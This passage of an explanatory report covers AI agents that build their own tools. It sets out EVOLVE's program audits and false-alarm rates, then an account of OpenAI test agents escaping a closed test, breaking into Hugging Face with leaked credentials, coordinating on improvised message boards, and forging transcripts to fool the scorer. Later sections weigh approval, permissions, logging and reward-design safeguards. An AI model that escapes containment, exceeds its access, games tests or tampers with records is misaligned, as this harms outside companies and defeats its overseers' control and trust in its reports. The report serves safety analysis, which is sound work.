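Before EVOLVE stores a program, a language model checks it for ten standard types of vulnerability, such as private data in log files. If the model finds one, it repairs the program and checks it again, for up to three rounds. EVOLVE discards programs that still fail.

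The instructions for writing the programs already warned against all ten types of flaw, yet on average over 20 per cent of the first versions had at least one. Half of GPT-4o's first versions for smart devices did. The audit reduced the flawed share from 44.8 to 8.2 per cent for DeepSeek's programs in the programming domain, and from 15.9 to 1.9 per cent for GPT-4o's in finance.

Security researchers who had not worked on EVOLVE also inspected 360 programs from before the repairs and 360 from after them. They found flaws in 86 of the first group (24 per cent) and 26 of the second (7 per cent). The model had missed 12 of the 86. It passed 335 of the second group, including six that the reviewers considered flawed. If EVOLVE kept only the programs that the model passed, fewer than 2 per cent of the programs in its library would have one of the ten flaws.

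That is a good result, but the check is narrow. Path traversal, the flaw in the archive extractor, is not among the ten types, so EVOLVE's audit might have missed it. The programs EVOLVE audits are also short and simple. Each takes the user's request and the agent's planned action, and returns only whether there is a risk. Finding a few malicious lines in a large outside project is much harder, and Yang and colleagues did not test their audit on tools that agents adopt.

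### Safety checks that accumulate

EVOLVE's main purpose is to decide whether an agent's actions are safe. A model first considers the request and the planned actions. If it sees a risk that requires a program, it writes one, then searches the library for a similar program and merges the two. EVOLVE runs the merged program in an isolated environment, and the model uses the outcome to reach its verdict.

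Yang and colleagues tested EVOLVE on three public collections of safe and risky agent behaviour, with four underlying models. They report its performance as an F1 score,

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

where the precision P is the share of alarms that are correct, and the recall R is the share of risky cases that the system flags. EVOLVE scored between 0.86 and 0.92 and beat four other defences in all 12 comparisons.

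Most of this performance seems to come from analysing each case afresh rather than from accumulated programs. On R-Judge, one of the three collections, EVOLVE scored 0.91 with DeepSeek. The score fell to 0.64 when the researchers limited EVOLVE to a fixed list of risks, but only to 0.89 when they stopped it from finding and merging stored programs. The experiments on self-written tools suggested the same conclusion.

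### False alarms and other costs

With DeepSeek, EVOLVE wrongly flagged roughly 11 per cent of the safe records in R-Judge. This false-alarm rate indicates how often a defence blocks harmless work, which the F1 score does not show directly. The estimate comes from EVOLVE's precision of 0.90, which together with its F1 score implies a recall of about 0.92. R-Judge has 301 risky records and 270 safe ones, so EVOLVE flagged about 277 of the risky records and about 31 of the safe ones.

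In ordinary use, far fewer than half of an agent's actions are likely to be risky. If 10 in 1,000 were, EVOLVE would catch about 9 of them at the same rates and raise about 110 false alarms. Reviewers who see a dozen harmless actions for every risky one may start approving flagged actions without looking.

The stored programs did worse when Yang and colleagues stopped adding to the library and gave it to GPT-4o unchanged. They tested it on 252 R-Judge records, and the published percentages imply that 155 were risky and 97 safe.

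| Condition | Risky records flagged, out of 155 | Safe records flagged, out of 97 | Model calls per record |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 152 | 91 | 1.00 |
| GPT-4o with the stored programs | 153 | 53 | 3.24 |

The programs prevented 38 false alarms, but GPT-4o still flagged more than half of the safe records. EVOLVE built the library while working through these same 252 records, so the programs might do worse on new ones. The complete system probably raises fewer false alarms because it can write a new program for each case and because its final prompt includes a warning against blocking too much.

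One of the published programs, which looks for attempts to run harmful commands, can raise false alarms. It flags the combination of a command that displays a file, a file name ending in `.log` or `.txt`, and the word "check" or "analyze" in the user's request. If someone asked an agent to check today's server log for errors, and the agent planned to display `server.log`, the program would report a risk. The final verdict could still overrule the program, but that would require another model call.

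The checks also take time. When the full system processed the same 252 records with GPT-4o, more than two thirds took at least 10 seconds each. That delay would hardly matter before a large payment, but an agent that waited 10 seconds before each of 20 routine steps would add more than three minutes to every task.

Yang and colleagues also let EVOLVE replace a dangerous plan with a safer one instead of refusing. This worked well in one case with a real robot arm, which had to move a knife along a path blocked by a cube. The new plan moved the cube first. In a household simulation, a request to heat a phone in a microwave became a plan to put the phone on a table. The researchers say this preserves what the user wanted, but the new plan prevents a fire without doing anything the user asked for. They do not report how often agents still complete ordinary tasks when EVOLVE is active.

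### Threats the checks have not met

To test EVOLVE against unseen attacks, Yang and colleagues took 50 risky R-Judge records and disguised them in four ways, such as translating them. EVOLVE identified 92 per cent of the translated cases, 94 per cent of those hidden by nested rewriting and all of those with wording designed to get past a model's safety training. Under nested rewriting, the share identified by a simpler, prompt-based defence fell from 88 to 64 per cent.

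The test cases were all risky, and they were new descriptions of familiar dangers. A system that flagged everything would have scored 100 per cent, so the test doesn't measure whether EVOLVE can distinguish a new threat from an unusual but harmless request.

The robot tests came closer to testing unfamiliar threats. EVOLVE stopped the robot arm from swinging a knife and from dropping a cube onto a person, although its original library contained neither risk. In the household simulation, it was right in 42 of 45 cases (93.3 per cent). The researchers designed the cases themselves, and even without a library, most language models could probably recognise that swinging a knife near a person is dangerous. None of their tests involved a poisoned tool description or malicious code in an adopted tool.

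### Ordinary software flaws or something new?

A careless programmer could have made most of the errors in the experiments by Shao and colleagues. Path traversal was a familiar mistake long before language models wrote code, and people also reuse old scripts in places they don't suit.

When an employee writes a script for colleagues, someone else often reads it before they rely on it, but an agent can write a tool, approve it, store it and use it on another person's files before anyone knows it exists. Lin and colleagues point out that the same agent then produces the tools and vouches for them. EVOLVE separates these roles only partly, because the same underlying model writes and audits the programs under different instructions. The model may miss the same flaw in the audit that it missed when writing the program.

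A tool library is a collection of files, so an operator can delete a harmful tool once someone identifies it. Lin and colleagues therefore overstate the problem when they call the accumulation of dangerous tools effectively irreversible. Persistence is still a concern, particularly in systems such as UCT and EVOLVE, where merging similar tools makes harmful code harder to remove. If the receipt scanner's code has become part of a general document reader, deleting the scanner no longer stops the leak. A record of where each tool's code came from would let the operator find other tools that contain the scanner's code.

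Researchers could measure how much stored tools contribute to failures by running the 25 hostile tasks with the agent's own stored tools, with an empty library, and with tools that a security expert had reviewed. If agents failed as often with an empty library as with their own tools, the main problem would be careless code. If they failed much less often with an empty library, reuse would be causing more of the failures.

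### What provoked failures say about ordinary use

The average failure rate of 65.5 per cent applies when a trap is present, so the practical risk also depends on how often agents meet such traps. Suppose an agent extracts 200 archives a day and one archive in 10,000 is hostile. It would meet a hostile archive about every 50 days and, at the average rate, handle one unsafely about every 76 days. An attacker who learns that a popular agent has the flaw can quickly increase this frequency by sending it hostile archives.

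The paired tasks also encouraged tool-making. The prompt included a promised reward for creating helpful tools and an imaginary $1,000,000 for a correct solution, but no request to consider security. Similarly, the instruction to rely on the readme made agents more likely to fail with outside projects. The rise in refusals from 7 to 69 per cent suggests that explicit security instructions would lower failure rates.

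The tests may understate the danger in other respects. Each agent could reuse its tool in only one further task, whereas a company might rely on the same script for years and share it among many agents. A flaw that matters in one archive out of 10,000 is unlikely to appear in a short trial, but quite likely to appear eventually in a widely used tool.

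## What deployed and internally tested agents have done

In the experiments so far, researchers decided which tools an agent could gain. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing gained several ways of acting that nobody had given them, and used them to break into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI described the case in a technical report that August. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt examined the agents' transcripts on OpenAI's premises for *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two of the three researchers work for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and the third works for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

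### The break-in at Hugging Face

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can turn a flaw in a program into a working attack. OpenAI ran the test in an environment meant to be closed off from the internet, and switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability. About 95 per cent of these agents used an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. Nearly all the others used the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol.

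OpenAI had given the agents ordinary programming tools, including an internal repository from which they could install software. Between 8 and 13 July, they gained access to the public internet. They found login credentials exposed online, including 14 for Hugging Face in a single public dataset. They used the software repository to exchange messages, although OpenAI had meant each agent to work alone. They also wrote their own programs, including one for sending instructions remotely to Hugging Face's servers.

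The agents used these means to run their own code on 41 of the workers that process datasets at Hugging Face and to download four private code repositories. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company found no evidence of tampering with its public models or datasets. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports that the company later reconstructed about 17,600 actions and found that the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets that seemed related to security tests. Gulf News reports that the agents also used exposed credentials to enter accounts at four other online services.

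Wijk and colleagues estimate that about 1,200 agents used the message board, sending more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so most never used the board. But once the attack was under way, over 90 per cent of the 533 agents then active on the board quickly joined in.

### What the agents were after

All the investigators concluded that the agents were trying to pass the test, and none found that they wanted to harm Hugging Face. In a July article in Fortune (2026), Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's analysis, said the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

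OpenAI and Hugging Face concluded that the agents were looking for solutions to the test, but Wijk and colleagues think the agents mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked. Many had already concluded that their task was impossible, so a published solution would have been of little use. They had also found a way to produce the secret string that a successful attack is supposed to reveal. But after reading a paper about ExploitGym, they expected the scorer to check their transcripts and reject a string obtained in the wrong way.

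The agents attacked another company to get past such a check, but OpenAI's scorer apparently didn't make one. As far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, the agents could have earned a perfect score by submitting the string at once.

The explanation from Wijk and colleagues seems better supported, because they had about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' written reasoning, while Hugging Face had only a record of actions. However, Wijk and colleagues had only six days and relied on GPT-5.6 Sol for most of the reading. That model took part in the attack, and they found that it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reviewing.

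On any of these accounts, the passing score was a proxy reward, and the new means of acting let agents raise it without the skill it was supposed to measure. The agents probably did not simply misunderstand the rules. Their instructions told them to use only the intended flaw, and Wijk and colleagues found that agents recognised the attack as out of scope and joined anyway.

### How training encouraged the search for new means

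OpenAI's review of earlier training runs suggests that the research model had learned to look for tools nobody had offered it. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a software library that it could test but not read. It got into the place where the library was stored, copied the code and received the reward. In another, an agent had to give a social-media post a particular time, but its interface had no setting for this. It took control of the machine to change the time and was again rewarded. OpenAI found that such probing became more common during one of the model's training runs.

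The message board may have a similar origin. OpenAI trains its models to work together through an official collaboration tool, and it believes this skill carried over to improvised channels. In May, an agent that needed a missing file left a note in the software repository: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" Earlier sections described how hard it is to get a model's skill with one tool to carry over to another, but here that seems to have happened when nobody wanted it to. OpenAI did not test this explanation by training a model without the collaboration tool.

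Impossible tasks made the search more likely. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, and 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the board came from that group. Agents that OpenAI allowed to reason for longer were also more likely to use the board. But difficulty alone doesn't explain which agents used it. If OpenAI had spread 30,000 agents evenly over the tasks, about 6,600 would have received one of the 198, over five times the number that used the board.

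These findings make the theory of power-seeking less important for explaining this case. Turner and colleagues showed that access to more options is useful for most randomly chosen goals, but training had rewarded these agents for obtaining access they were not supposed to have.

### Signs before the attack

Agents had escaped before the July break-in. Around 26 May, an OpenAI team observed an agent using a message board and saw cases of forbidden internet access. On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged agents scanning the internal network, and the on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. On 4 July, the agents' traffic crashed the software repository. OpenAI found signs of a serious compromise, took the repository offline and closed the routes it had identified. Tests resumed on 7 July, and agents had a new message board running within two days.

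Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as warnings that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. OpenAI accepts that, with hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. It says the leaders responsible for incidents did not grasp the message board's significance in early July. Several teams each had part of the evidence.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion first and disclosed it on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible. OpenAI linked the intrusion to its own agents on 20 July, a week after the attack ended, when it found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials in its own clean-up.

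### Other incidents, and why nobody knows the rate

Agents from OpenAI also used a public website as a message board. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that researchers led by the Nightingale Collective found roughly 17,000 posts on DSEwiki, a German wiki for software developers that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. A September article in Fortune (2026) adds that when moderators began deleting the pages in June, one agent posted a workaround for the others.

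OpenAI knew about this episode but did not disclose it. According to Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, the company considered it "similar to the ones we'd shared" and said standards for reporting such events were overdue. OpenAI has also reported that its models reached the public internet during security tests with reduced safeguards at two outside testing partners.

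On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack and other incidents. The state alleges that OpenAI told investigators it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing but had made only 27 of these public. IBTimes UK notes that no court has tested these claims and that the figure doesn't mean 80 successful attacks. The complaint also describes an escape on 20 September, after OpenAI had strengthened its security. OpenAI allegedly detected it within minutes, but nothing stopped the training run automatically, and it continued for two more hours until people intervened. OpenAI told CBS News (*California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*) that the suit singles it out over a problem every major AI laboratory has identified.

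Anthropic, Meta and Google have also had incidents, which they traced to misconfigured tests. If testers leave a connection open by mistake, an agent may reach a real company's computers without getting around any barrier, and may have no way to tell that those computers are not part of the test. OpenAI's agents, by contrast, had to get past controls that were in place. This difference matters for judging the agents, but the harm to the company can be the same in either case.

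Even an accurate count of incidents would not give a rate without the total number of runs. Eighty losses of control would be one in 125 if there were 10,000 runs, but one in 125,000 if there were ten million. Developers could supply the total, since OpenAI says it has already searched millions of past runs for misaligned behaviour. They would also have to agree on what counts as an incident, because an agent that tries a forbidden web address and gives up is very different from one that enters another company's network.

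### Would the usual safeguards have prevented it?

Customers use OpenAI's models with protections that the July agents lacked. These include filters for dangerous requests, standing instructions to stay within bounds and, in the coding product Codex, an "auto-review" mode. In that mode, a second model examines tool calls that need special permission, then blocks the risky ones or asks the user.

After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how readily a model attacks infrastructure outside its task. The company reports that this tendency can fall more than a hundredfold when the model runs with ChatGPT's production software and instructions. Using recordings from the incident, OpenAI also found that auto-review would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run tested.

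These results are encouraging, but OpenAI calls the experiments preliminary, and the technical report's summary omits the number of runs. A hundredfold reduction may also offer less protection than it seems to when many agents run at once. If 700 of 30,000 agents would otherwise join an attack, the reduction would still leave seven. Those seven could still matter, since one agent found the credentials that hundreds of others later used. But the attack grew because agents met on the message board, and a board with only seven visitors might never have led to an attack.

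Recordings can't settle the matter either, because they show only what the agent did when nothing stopped it. A working reviewer would have blocked the first action it flagged, and the agent might then have given up or tried another route.

The review by Wijk and colleagues does not fill this gap, because the scope they agreed with OpenAI excluded the effectiveness of safeguards. It also excluded how the behaviour arose in training. The Decoder reports that METR wants future investigations to cover the causes in training and whether the developer's remedies would address them, and that this could take weeks or months.

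Another reason not to rely too heavily on production safeguards is that developers switch them off to measure what a model can do. The next test of a powerful model may also run without them, and containing the model would then depend mainly on how well the test environment is isolated.

### Tools that agents gave to each other

On the message board, agents adopted programs they had not written and no person had checked. Wijk and colleagues identified 5,855 shared files, many of them compressed bundles, along with programs in Python and JavaScript. The researchers ran or inspected only a small number, so the proportion of these tools that were faulty or harmful is unknown.

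Useful methods spread quickly between agents. After one agent found a way to make Hugging Face's servers reveal data and another posted a working copy of the method, hundreds of agents stopped what they were doing and joined the attack. The share of agents on the board taking part rose from about 20 per cent to over 90 per cent.

Stopping the agents that made a tool did not always prevent later agents from using it. On 19 July, agents based on a different unreleased model found code and key material that earlier agents had left in OpenAI's repository, and used them to regain administrator access. Lin and colleagues warned about this kind of persistence in stored tools.

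The agents also interfered with software that OpenAI's own systems trusted. They replaced the repository's stored copy of a test program with a version they controlled, under the same name. OpenAI found no evidence that any other system ran it, but an approval tied to the program's name would have allowed the false copy to run. A cryptographic fingerprint, a short code computed from a file's contents, gives better protection because changing the file changes the code. The agents must also be unable to edit the list of approved fingerprints.

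After some agents began impersonating others on the board, the agents developed a way to sign messages cryptographically.

### Four ways to limit new tools

The most direct control is to require approval before an agent first uses a new tool. The host withholds the tool until a person or a reviewing model accepts it, and asks again if the tool's code or description changes. This control does not cover new uses of tools that are already approved. In July, the agents' most important tool was the software repository, which OpenAI had approved and which they needed to install packages. They had first used it as a message board in May, with the credentials OpenAI had given them and without exploiting any flaw.

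Permissions for each tool can prevent some of those uses. An agent that installs packages needs to read from the repository, but not to leave files there for others. OpenAI's agents shared a credential, so any of them could write where the rest could read. After the crash on 4 July, OpenAI removed the shared credential from new work and restricted the requests agents could make. The agents then found another way to leave messages. Narrow permissions reduce what an agent can do by ordinary means, but they are only as reliable as the software that enforces them.

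A third control is to make access expire. If a credential works for only an hour, an agent that finds it in a year-old dataset can't use it. The credentials exposed online were useful in July because they still worked, and some agents lost their access when Hugging Face revoked its keys on 13 July. Expiry is much less effective if an agent becomes able to issue new credentials, as OpenAI's agents did inside its repository.

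Finally, a company can record every tool an agent adds, where it came from and what the agent did with it. Hugging Face used such records to reconstruct the attack in hours. The records are reliable only if they are stored where the agent can't alter them. Wijk and colleagues found that at least a fifth of the agents in their sample showed clear interest in altering their own transcripts, always to deceive the automated scorer. The agents built a tool that made the record show a different command from the one they had run, and at least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts contained signs of its use.

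OpenAI gives a more reassuring account, reporting that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors rely on. The two teams may have examined different records. Wijk and colleagues add that the false entries they noticed were small, obvious tests and that setting up the trick left visible traces, but they cannot rule out subtler cases. Recording each call in the software that carries it out, beyond the agent's control, is safer than recording it in the environment where the agent works.

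### Speed against risk

Requiring a person to approve every new tool would remove much of the benefit of letting agents make tools. In the Live-SWE-agent experiments, where the system deletes the scripts at the end of each task, Claude wrote about 3.3 tools per problem on a sample of the software-repair tasks. At that rate, the full set of 500 problems would need about 1,650 approvals, which would take 55 hours at two minutes each.

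Whether a check is worth its cost depends on what the tool could do. Let p be the chance that a tool is harmful, L the loss if it is, d the chance that the check catches it and c the cost of checking, delay included. The check pays for itself if

d × p × L > c

With invented figures of p = 1/1,000, d = 0.5 and c = $20, the loss would have to exceed $40,000. A script that adds up columns in a temporary folder is unlikely to do that much damage, but a tool that sends payments could easily do so.

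The value of d also depends on how many approval requests people receive. A reviewer who approves nine out of ten requests without reading them catches a tenth of what they would catch by reading them all, which raises the break-even loss to $400,000. Asking for approval of every action can therefore make review less effective for the few tools that matter.

Hugging Face's response to the attack shows another drawback of tight limits. When its staff tried to analyse the intruder's commands with commercial models, the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they looked like an attack. The staff switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model they could run on their own machines. The providers' safeguards restricted requests rather than tools, but slow approval of tools could hinder defenders similarly, and people under pressure tend to work around it.

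The case against letting agents add tools unasked is that the largest losses may fall on someone other than the company running them. OpenAI's agents needed to install software to do their work, and OpenAI benefited from the convenience, but Hugging Face had to rebuild servers and replace credentials without gaining anything. A company that counts only its own losses will check too little, which is one argument for outside rules or legal liability.

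A sensible rule would let agents freely write scripts that can access only a temporary workspace, but require approval for anything that adds network access, credentials, permanent storage or contact with other agents. The July agents gained all four. This would save most of the 55 hours in the example above, but it depends on the workspace being truly closed, which OpenAI's was not.

Developers can also reduce an agent's incentive to look for new means. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) lists "difficult tasks without a safe exit" among the factors behind the incident. An exit would let the agent report that a task is impossible and earn some reward for being right. The size of that reward is hard to set. If stopping earns 0.3 and success earns 1, an agent that maximises its expected reward will continue whenever its chance of success, including by cheating undetected,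 is above 30 per cent. A higher reward for stopping would make cheating less attractive, but would also lead the agent to abandon hard tasks it could have solved honestly.
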